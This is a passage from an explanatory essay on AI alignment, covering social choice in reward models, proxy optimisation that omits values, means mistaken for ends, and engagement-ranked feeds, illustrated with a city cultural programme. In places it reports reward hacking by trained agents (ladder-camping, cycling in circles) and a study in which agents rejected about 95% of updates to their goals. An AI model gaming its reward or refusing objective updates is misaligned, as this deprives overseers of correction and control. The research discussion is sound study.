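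The service has to allocate its 100 slots somehow, so, as people usually reply, it will make a trade-off whether or not it writes one down. Writing it down at least lets residents dispute it. But choosing a split of 60 and 40 does not prove that it was better than 50 and 50.

Korinek and Balwit suggest settling for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose residents agree only that the weight on heritage should be between 0.4 and 0.6. With the concave objective, the best season then has between 31 and 69 heritage works. This rules out the more extreme seasons, and the council can choose among the rest by debate or by taking turns. A system that makes thousands of decisions an hour cannot consult a council each time, so its developers have to add a rule for the unranked cases, and that rule will involve another trade-off between the values.

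### Whose weights count

People also weight values differently. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes into account everyone it affects. In one example, the operator of a social network learns that its recommendations increase political polarisation and keeps using them, so the system is directly but not socially aligned. Sliders that let people set their own weights avoid part of the problem for a personal feed, but a programme shared by a whole city has to apply one set of weights to all its residents.

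Voting is an obvious way to try to combine their views. In the earlier example of the practice sessions, suppose residents choose between three seasons, each devoted mainly to one activity.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Heritage | Unfamiliar | Participation |
| 35% | Unfamiliar | Participation | Heritage |
| 25% | Participation | Heritage | Unfamiliar |

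Among residents, 65% prefer heritage to unfamiliar works, 75% prefer unfamiliar works to participation, and 60% prefer participation to heritage. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because heritage would have to score higher than itself.

The order of voting then decides the result. If the council votes first between heritage and unfamiliar works, and then between the winner and participation, participation wins. If it starts with unfamiliar works and participation, heritage wins, and if it starts with participation and heritage, unfamiliar works win.

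### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons from many people are also combining votes, usually without choosing a voting rule. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each option a has a single reward r(a) and that people choose a over b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Training selects the rewards that best predict the recorded choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when those choices also depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who made them, the rewards rank options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over another option.

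*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting reward model gives a higher reward to the option that wins more often on average. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and raising an option's reward always raises its predicted win rate.

In the city's vote, unfamiliar works win 35% of comparisons with heritage and 75% with participation, averaging 55%. Heritage averages 52.5% and participation 42.5%. The reward model would therefore reward the unfamiliar season most, although 65% of residents prefer heritage to it.

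The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any reward to each option. Real reward models meet neither condition, so the result describes a tendency of the method. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and diverged from the average benefit.

The Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the mention loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it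 out. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained only 0.1 points, so no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage, since a rule that followed the strongest feelings would give fanatics more influence. In effect, the Borda count replaces the strength of a person's preference for an option with the share of options they rank below it. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues note that this favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think it favours bland answers.

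Voters can exploit the rule by misreporting their rankings. In the city, 40% of voters favour heritage. If some of them, making up 15% of all voters, falsely rank unfamiliar works last, the average for unfamiliar works falls to 47.5%, the average for participation rises to 50%, and heritage wins with 52.5%.

Near-duplicates can change the winner without any dishonesty. If the service adds a second unfamiliar season that residents find no better or worse than the first, heritage has two rivals it usually beats, so its average rises to 56.7%, while each unfamiliar season now averages 53.3%. The problem matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, giving less weight to answers in crowded regions restores stability, but developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

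Rewards that depend on a few shared features can violate even unanimous preferences. Suppose a reward model's only input is the share of heritage works in a season, and its reward rises or falls linearly with that share. If every resident prefers an even mixture to both extremes, the model cannot rank the mixture first. The service's original linear objective had the same limitation.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, repair such rankings by adding a separate correction to the reward of each option. Where majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it but keep every unanimous one. The corrections exist only for options that people have already compared, so only the linear part of the reward can score new answers. They therefore also penalise the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, which reduces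 its errors but makes the corrections larger in total. On a real dataset, this linear part violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the standard method.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

Several methods are designed to preserve the disagreement that a single reward hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of rewards for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no label showing which criterion was used. A standard reward model gave a harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. With the best version of the new model, judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

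The improvement came from the cautious rule, since the same model did worse than the standard one (32.1%) when it used the average of the range. Caution is useful for avoiding harmful answers, but it lowers the reward for anything people disagree about. In the city, it would lower the score of a foreign film that a third of residents love and the rest dislike.

A different approach is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a share of the vote, so that the combined share of the models favouring one answer over another matches the share of people who favour it. Three models with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would reproduce the city's vote exactly, including its cycle. The method does not require data on who made each comparison, and in experiments its sets of models matched people's disagreement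 better than the best possible single reward.

Developers have to train and run several models, however, and finding an exact match is computationally intractable in general, even for a single question. The models also may not correspond to real groups. If half the residents prefer old music to new and half prefer old plays to new, those percentages could come from either two camps or four.

A third method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the percentages directly instead of rewards. It searches for a way of answering that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. When majorities form a cycle, it has to randomise its answers. For the city, it would choose heritage with a probability of 50%, participation with 30% and unfamiliar works with 20%, even though unfamiliar works has the highest Borda count.

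*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares Nash learning with standard training by how much average benefit each can lose in the worst case. This loss depends on β, which is higher when people more reliably choose the option they like better. At β = 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time. In the worst case, Nash learning can then achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average benefit, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more.

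The guarantee weakens as β rises because people who reliably choose the better option reveal little about how much better they think it is. For large β, the worst case under standard training is at least about twice as bad as the guarantee. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do, the loss can grow exponentially with β. These results describe the least favourable populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

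More informative feedback would help developers combine conflicting values. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Developers would then have to record which comparisons came from the same person, which would somewhat reduce privacy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that maximising the average reward across types of people may require labels that datasets often lack. *MixDPO* (2026) models how strongly people prefer one answer to another, whereas earlier work on diverse preferences mostly treated this strength as uniform.

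Even with complete information about people's preferences, developers would have to choose a formula for combining them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the benefits to one person from each half gives 4 (2 × 2) for the first answer and 3 (3 × 1) for the second. The product favours equality for the same reason that the square roots favoured a mixed season. The survey therefore treats averages, equal weights for groups, consensus and protection of the worst-off as different moral priorities. It applies the same reasoning to safety limits, which exclude some people's preferences, and asks developers to report who set each limit and whether it silences some groups more than others.

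## What happens to values the objective leaves out

The previous section left out the practice sessions to simplify the arithmetic. A real cultural service might leave them out of its objective because they are hard to measure. Its booking system shows how many heritage and unfamiliar works are on the programme, but not whether anyone is learning the local dance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when an AI system optimises an objective that covers only some of what people care about.

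### A model with limited resources

The model describes the world as a list of features, each with a number that can't fall below a minimum. People want more of every feature, so true value rises whenever any one of them rises. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, determines which combinations are possible, much as the 100 slots limit what the city can put on.

People in the model can change the world only through an AI system. Because they cannot list everything they care about, they give the system a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The system then changes the world gradually, within the cost limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the route the system takes, and it does not give the system a goal of doing harm.

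Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the service's final season still contained one practice session. Removing it would free a slot without changing the proxy, which does not depend on practice sessions. Filling that slot with a heritage work would raise the proxy, so the season could not have been final. The same reasoning applies to any omitted feature above its minimum.

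The proof works only if the omitted feature uses a resource that a measured feature could use instead. The ushers' politeness would be safe if it took no time or money from the programme. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the paper relies heavily on the assumptions that features always add value and cost, without discussing them much.

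### The city programme without participation

Suppose the service maximises √h + √u, which counts only heritage and unfamiliar works. This formula omits the practice sessions, which are also part of preservation, even though it has a term for each of the residents' two values and correctly uses diminishing returns and equal weights.

This year's season has 30 heritage works, 30 unfamiliar works and 40 practice sessions. Its true value is 17.28, just below the maximum of 17.32. The table shows the programme as the service replaces practice sessions with equal numbers of heritage and unfamiliar works.

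| Heritage works | Unfamiliar works | Practice sessions | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 10.95 | 17.28 |
| 33 | 33 | 34 | 11.49 | 17.32 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.65 | 17.12 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 13.42 | 16.58 |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 14.00 | 15.41 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective rises in every row, while the true value rises slightly, declines slowly and then drops. Removing the last two remaining practice sessions raises the objective by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.27. The drop comes at the end because practice has diminishing returns, so the last sessions removed are the most valuable.

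The final season has more heritage works than the first, but residents now only watch their culture and no longer practise it. Someone who looked only at the objective would think both preservation and openness had improved. If the service had picked one of the 5,151 possible seasons at random, the true value would have averaged about 15.9, so a thorough search does worse than chance here. The real loss could be larger if the heritage works rely on the practice sessions for performers.

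### A recommendation feed with four features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the amounts of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of these amounts at 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

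Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers therefore use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The feed starts in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. If diversity and well-being start at 7 and revenue and engagement quality at 1, the feed uses the whole budget and has a true value of 16.

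Suppose the system raises the two measured features together and lowers the other two together. The true value rises to 20 as the proxy goes from 2 to 10, then falls to 16 as the proxy reaches 14. Over the last 0.14 of proxy, the true value falls by another 1.86, and diversity and well-being drop to 0. Designers who watched only the early results would have good reason to think the proxy was working.

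Measuring a different pair of features does not solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried all six pairs, and each time the true value eventually fell below where it started.

### When the loss has no limit

Reducing a feature to its minimum does not always cause harm. If every heritage work were worth 2 and every practice session 1, with no diminishing returns for either, the service would be right to drop the practice sessions. Harm therefore requires a further condition, such as compactness, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in their second theorem.

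Compactness requires that, for any level of true value, the states that are within the cost limit and reach that level form a closed and bounded set, even when the features' minimums are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either over the cost limit or worth less than that level. The example with values of 2 and 1 fails this test because, on paper, the service could keep exchanging practice sessions for heritage works forever, even into negative numbers, and the true value would keep rising.

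According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if optimising a proxy that omits a feature can lower the true value without limit. This means that for any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy will bring the true value down to that level or below if the minimum of that feature is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to this result uses the same exchange as before. Compactness guarantees that one state has the highest proxy value among the possible states whose true value is at least the chosen level. Lowering the omitted feature from there, and using the freed resources to increase a measured one, raises the proxy further. If the omitted feature's minimum is low enough to allow this step, the state with the highest proxy value overall must have a true value below the chosen level.

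Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the compactness condition. It holds if true value and cost are both sums with one term per feature, each extra unit of a feature costs at least some fixed amount, and the true value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

The paper presents the recommendation feed as a case of this theorem, but it fits only in part. The square of a number increases as the number falls below zero, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The decline therefore stops at 14.14, however low the minimums are. The example shows how a proxy can make a feed worse, but not how the loss can become unlimited.

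### Neth's objections to compactness

The philosopher Sven Neth finds the model useful but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) describes a world with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose true value is x + y. Neither feature can be below 0, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each further unit of happiness costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is too hard to measure and someone maximises happiness alone, the world ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

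Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. A world that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, has lost 1.75, while one that began with 2 of each, a total of 4, has gained 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that the proxy does harm. The second world avoids a loss because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the same proxy would lead to a total of about −5.7.

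Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit. If value can never fall below 0, the set of states with a value of at least 0 includes every state, even those in which some feature has fallen as far as one likes. That set is unbounded, so compactness fails. Neth gives the example of passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1. This does not change which states are better than others, and maximising happiness still leads to the same state with no beauty, but compactness, which held for x + y, now fails.

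### Two conditions based on balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every possible state with the highest true value. Maximising the proxy brings all omitted features to their minimums, so when this condition holds, it cannot lead to the best state. The city meets the condition because its best season has 33 practice sessions. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the best settlement would give something to at least one party absent from the talks.

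Optimising a proxy can miss the best state and still improve on today's, so Neth also proposes a stricter condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are now. The city's current season meets this condition because its true value is above 14.14, the most that any season without practice sessions can reach. If the city instead had a season with 90 heritage works, 5 unfamiliar works and 5 practice sessions, the condition would fail, because the true value would be 13.96 and optimising the incomplete objective would improve it slightly.

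Both conditions require less information about values than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. So neither requires measuring how much better one state is than another.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that optimisation brings the omitted features to their minimums, the assumption adds only that this would be worse than the present. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it holds without knowing a formula for true value. For example, the service could ask residents whether any season without practice sessions could be better than this year's.

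Neth also measures the loss with both comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the difference between the best possible true value and the one the proxy leads to, which is 3.18 for the city. Actual proxy loss is the same difference measured from the starting point, or 3.14. The ideal loss is how much the service should be willing to give up to measure what it has left out. A well-balanced season with only 67 slots would have a true value of 14.18, so the service could give up 33 of its 100 slots to measure participation and still do slightly better than with the incomplete objective.

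The world would have changed without the AI system too, so the starting point is not always the right comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a system's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Much theoretical work compares them with the best possible result, which cannot distinguish a harmful system from one that helps less than it could. In a small simulated world where people gradually improve their situation, the value without the system is 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. A system that froze this world in its current state would do no harm by the standard of Actual Balance, but it would destroy almost half of the value. In the city, comparing with the starting point could instead overstate the harm. If the last dance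 teachers were about to retire, some of the practice sessions would have disappeared under any objective.

### Other proxies and the long run

Neth mentions two ways a proxy can be wrong besides leaving out features. First, it can include every feature but combine them too simply, for example by adding them without weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses proxies that trade off the right features at the wrong rates. Second, a proxy can measure something people do not care about but that usually accompanies what they do care about. For example, a theatre might maximise ticket sales because full audiences have usually enjoyed the show.

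The first theorem also applies to the theatre, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it includes. If spending money on rehearsals makes a play more enjoyable but spending it on advertising would sell more tickets, the theatre will move the money to advertising. Sales and enjoyment were correlated when nobody was trying to maximise sales, but maximising sales breaks that correlation.

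The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. A system that stops early, or that controls only a small part of the world, may never reach that point. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah calls the model a nice formalisation of several important ideas, but doubts that AI systems will by default act as maximisers of a utility function in the real world. Neth considers the long run relevant to AI because developers apply a lot of optimisation pressure in training, and because a flawed proxy can do more damage when a system operates across the planet.

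### Limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the system keep every omitted feature constant. The designers set the proxy equal to the true value with the omitted features fixed at their current levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. With the number of practice sessions fixed at 40, the service would change a season of 50 heritage and 10 unfamiliar works to one of 30 and 30, raising its true value from 16.56 to 17.28. It would never reach the best season, because that requires changing the number of practice sessions.

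In the city, someone can name the feature to protect, but in general the system would have to avoid affecting many features that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty and point to early research on restricting changes to the world as a whole.

Keeping features constant can also be undesirable. One of the NeurIPS reviewers gives the example of a growing tree whose height is not part of the proxy. The system would have to keep cutting the tree to keep its height constant. Similarly, if a local craft suddenly became popular, the service would have to turn residents away to keep participation where it was.

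One solution is to penalise only the changes that the system causes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It estimates how much the action would reduce value in several hypothetical situations and uses the average loss as a penalty. A tree's natural growth therefore incurs no penalty. But the method depends on good predictions of what would happen without the action, and on the hypothetical situations covering what people care about. Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty, so a service could let a dance die out through neglect without lowering its score.

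Penalties can reduce useful work as well as harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested AI agents that could do favours for one another, including "trap" favours that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced how often agents did favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Some harm remained even though the researchers knew which harm they wanted to prevent, so protecting a value that nobody has thought of should be harder.

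### Revising the objective as the world changes

The second remedy in the 2020 paper is to let people look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted features only as far as its gains in the proxy require.

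If a system is efficient, people can choose proxies that work for a while. A feature's sensitivity is the true value gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it requires. If the proxy contains the most sensitive features, small gains in the proxy also increase true value, because resources move to those features from ones that are currently less sensitive. People have to change the proxy before the order of sensitivities changes.

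Every slot costs the city the same, so the true value is most sensitive to the activity with the fewest slots. At 30 heritage works, 30 unfamiliar works and 40 practice sessions, the best proxy with two features is therefore √h + √u, the same objective that later removes every practice session. Optimising this proxy until the season reaches 33, 33 and 34 raises the true value to 17.32. The service should stop there, because the true value is then about equally sensitive to all three activities.

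Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the system keeps everything else constant. Starting from 50 heritage works, 10 unfamiliar works and 40 practice sessions, the service would first exchange heritage for unfamiliar works until it had 30 of each, raising the true value from 16.56 to 17.28. It could then exchange practice sessions for heritage works until it had 35 of each, raising the true value to 17.31. Further exchanges would follow the same pattern. This process approaches the best possible state if each extra unit of a feature adds no more value than the last and takes at least as many resources.

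The main objection is that people would need to know most of what they were unable to write down. As one NeurIPS reviewer points out, calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true value, and anyone who knows the true value could use it as the objective. Neth adds that any feature may have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can reply that a rough sense of what is in short supply is easier to get than a complete formula. For example, residents may well notice that there are too few dance classes. But the theorem assumes exact sensitivities, so it does not guarantee that a rough sense is enough.

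Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which people only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse. They use the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse and look for a better one. This may not lead to the best state, and some damage may occur before they notice. For example, a city may still have excellent dancers for years after it cancels the classes that trained them. Even when people notice a decline, they have to work out whether the system caused it.

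Developers of language models already revise their proxies by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this in a controlled benchmark where researchers could compare the reward model with the preferences it was supposed to learn. Over successive rounds, the trained models tended to exploit the reward model's errors less, but performance gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original model worked reliably, though it limited how far training could go, while other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early mistakes. The results are encouraging because nobody had to calculate sensitivities. However, new judgements can only restore an omitted value if it affects what the raters see, and someone comparing two concert programmes would not learn from them that the dance classes had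 closed.

People also have to revise the objective often enough to keep pace with the system. The *Alignment Newsletter* notes that update frequency matters in the model even when changes to the world are reversible. Delay can be worse in a real city, because a dance may be impossible to revive once its last teachers have died.

Finally, the system has to accept the new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it does, but a system may score higher on its current proxy by refusing a replacement. In a toy simulation with ripe and unripe fruit, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that agents trained with a standard method rejected about 95% of updates to their goals, while agents whose goals the researchers had modified to make updates acceptable accepted about 98%.

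## Recording means, habits and mistaken beliefs as goals

Suppose the cultural service adds participation back into its objective. It still cannot easily tell who is learning the local dance, so it counts visits to the city archive, where many dancers first became interested after seeing old photographs and written descriptions of the dance. The objective now covers all three activities, but for participation it rewards a means to the goal instead of the goal itself.

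### Means recorded as ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant cannot tell whether she likes vegetables or eats them only for her health. If she likes them, it should cook them more often, but if she cares about health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

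In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, a state's reward is how good the state is in itself. Its value is how much reward the system can expect from there on. "State value" is a clearer name, because this sense of the word is unrelated to values such as tradition. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a win has a reward of 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. Keeping the queen earns no reward, but it usually leads to a position with a higher state value. Reward and state value are easy to confuse, partly because AI researchers use the word "reward" for both, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

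Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much damage a slight confusion can do. The system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which is only a means and has a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is what people want and has a large reward M. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

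With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a system that always moves on reaches the terminal goal about once every 102 steps and earns 0.97 per step on average. A system that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. The table shows each state's reward, its state value relative to the common state, and a proxy made up of 95% reward and 5% state value.

| State | Reward | State value | Proxy |
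|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

A system that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, where it collects 3.9 at every step, because moving on brings in only about 104 every 102 steps, or 1.02 per step. Its average true reward is then −1. The proxy looks harmless because it still gives the terminal goal by far the highest reward.

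Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed share of state value, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a share of 10%, their proof covers every M above 900 and every ε below 1/30. The theorem applies only to this three-state world, but they expect similar failures wherever a system can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit unrewarding states that lead to something good. They acknowledge that real objectives are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and state value.

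The archive has both features. Suppose the service gives its recommendation system 10 points when a resident joins a dance group and 1 point for each archive visit, because one visitor in ten used to join. If the system introduces a resident to a dance group after one visit, it earns 11 points, and the resident then spends evenings dancing and stops visiting the archive. If it instead sends the resident monthly reminders about family records, and each one leads to a visit, it earns 12 points every year. The system will therefore send the reminders, and residents will keep visiting the archive without joining a dance group.

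Developers can make the same mistake when they learn a reward from people's choices. They usually show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that people choose the one with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that people add the state value of each clip's end point to its total reward. For example, someone watching a robot look for treasure will prefer a clip in which it walks towards the treasure to one in which it walks away, even if it finds nothing in either.

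When both stretches are single steps from the same state, they differ only in where they end, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two end states. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward then equals the state value, up to a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, maximising this learned reward gives the worst possible result whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and state value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, but their proof for learned rewards covers only single steps. The learning method is partly at fault in these cases because it misinterprets people's choices.

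Something similar has happened in practice in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high in states from which people expected success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good sessions. Early in treatment, a human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, and later for much longer. A system that earned reward for each short success could repeat the one-minute exercise forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

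Rewarding intermediate steps is still popular because it speeds up learning. A system rewarded only for success may take a very long time to succeed even once. But a system rewarded for the steps can repeat them to collect more reward. In one early experiment, an agent steering a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles. A method by Andrew Ng and others avoids this by deducting the same amount when the agent loses progress, so a full circle earns nothing. The service could likewise give a point when a resident starts visiting the archive and deduct it when the resident stops, so that repeat visits add nothing.

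Van Roy describes a method for learning rewards from choices that estimates reward and state value separately, so that the system can maximise only the reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even very slight mixing of the two leads to failure.

### Mistaken expectations

People can also state an objective that would be right if the machine worked the way they imagine. Suppose the service wants more residents to see unfamiliar works and rewards its booking system for the share of seats filled. The staff think the system can only change the advertising. But it also assigns rooms, so it moves a foreign theatre company from a 400-seat hall to a 30-seat studio, which then fills every night.

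*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines misspecification in terms of such mistakes. A person expects a system to behave in certain ways, such as reaching one place and keeping out of another, and chooses a reward that would produce this behaviour in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if maximising it in the real world can violate any of those expectations.

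Their simplest example has two buttons, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human supervisor has them the wrong way round. The supervisor can only reward pressing a button, because the system earns rewards only for actions and cannot act after reaching an end state. Rewarding the button that the supervisor believes to be safe leads to the unsafe state. Rewarding the other button would lead to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject that reward as a mistake. No reward is both acceptable to the supervisor and successful in practice, so there is no "true" reward for the system to work out. It can usefully work out the supervisor's expectation that it will end up somewhere safe.

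The impossibility depends on rewarding actions, because if the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, it would not matter which button led there. Rewarding outcomes is therefore often safer than rewarding the actions someone believes will produce them, but people still tend not to mention outcomes they consider impossible. Someone who thinks a robot cannot jump onto a table, for example, will not think to penalise it for doing so.

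In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the system reconstructs the person's expectations from the stated reward and asks about any that conflict. The method assumes that the system knows how the person imagines the world. The system works out all the best plans under the stated reward in that imagined world. The person may want it to reach the states that every best plan visits and avoid those that none visits. The person cannot object to a state that only some of the best plans visit, because someone who objected would have chosen a different reward.

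The system next looks for a real-world plan that visits every state the person may want and none that they may want to avoid. If it finds one, it can act without asking. Otherwise, it asks about the states that cause the conflict and uses the answers to search again. The booking system might ask whether it has to avoid moving plays to the studio, which would have revealed the staff's mistake before the season began.

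In tests on five kinds of simulated grid, with up to 144 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of an older method, which looks for a single reward that fits both worlds, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The older method could not ask questions, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps. The new method guarantees that the system violates no expectations, but only if its model of the person's beliefs is accurate and the person answers correctly. In the tests, the researchers supplied the beliefs and a program gave the answers. The city's staff would have to describe what they think the booking system can do, which they may never have thought about.

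### Habits recorded as wants

Many systems infer what people want from what they do. Economists call these inferred wants revealed preferences, and the wants people report stated preferences. A platform that ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies relies on revealed preferences, although people often click on things they would rather not see. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot reveal whether someone wants to have the desires they act on. A person who enjoys celebrity gossip and a person who wishes they could stop reading it may click on the same links.

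In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far the two kinds of preference diverge on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets in the user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological set was the baseline because it reflects the user's choices about whom to follow, without the effect of the ranking.

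Participants saw the tweets in random order, rated the emotions and political content of each, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. The table gives the differences between the engagement and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary in the chronological timeline. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

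| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing political group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement timeline. Participants slightly preferred that timeline overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Engagement is therefore an imperfect measure of what people want, especially for political tweets.

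Milli and colleagues then ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by the participant's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, these attacks became much rarer and the timeline no longer favoured the reader's own side.

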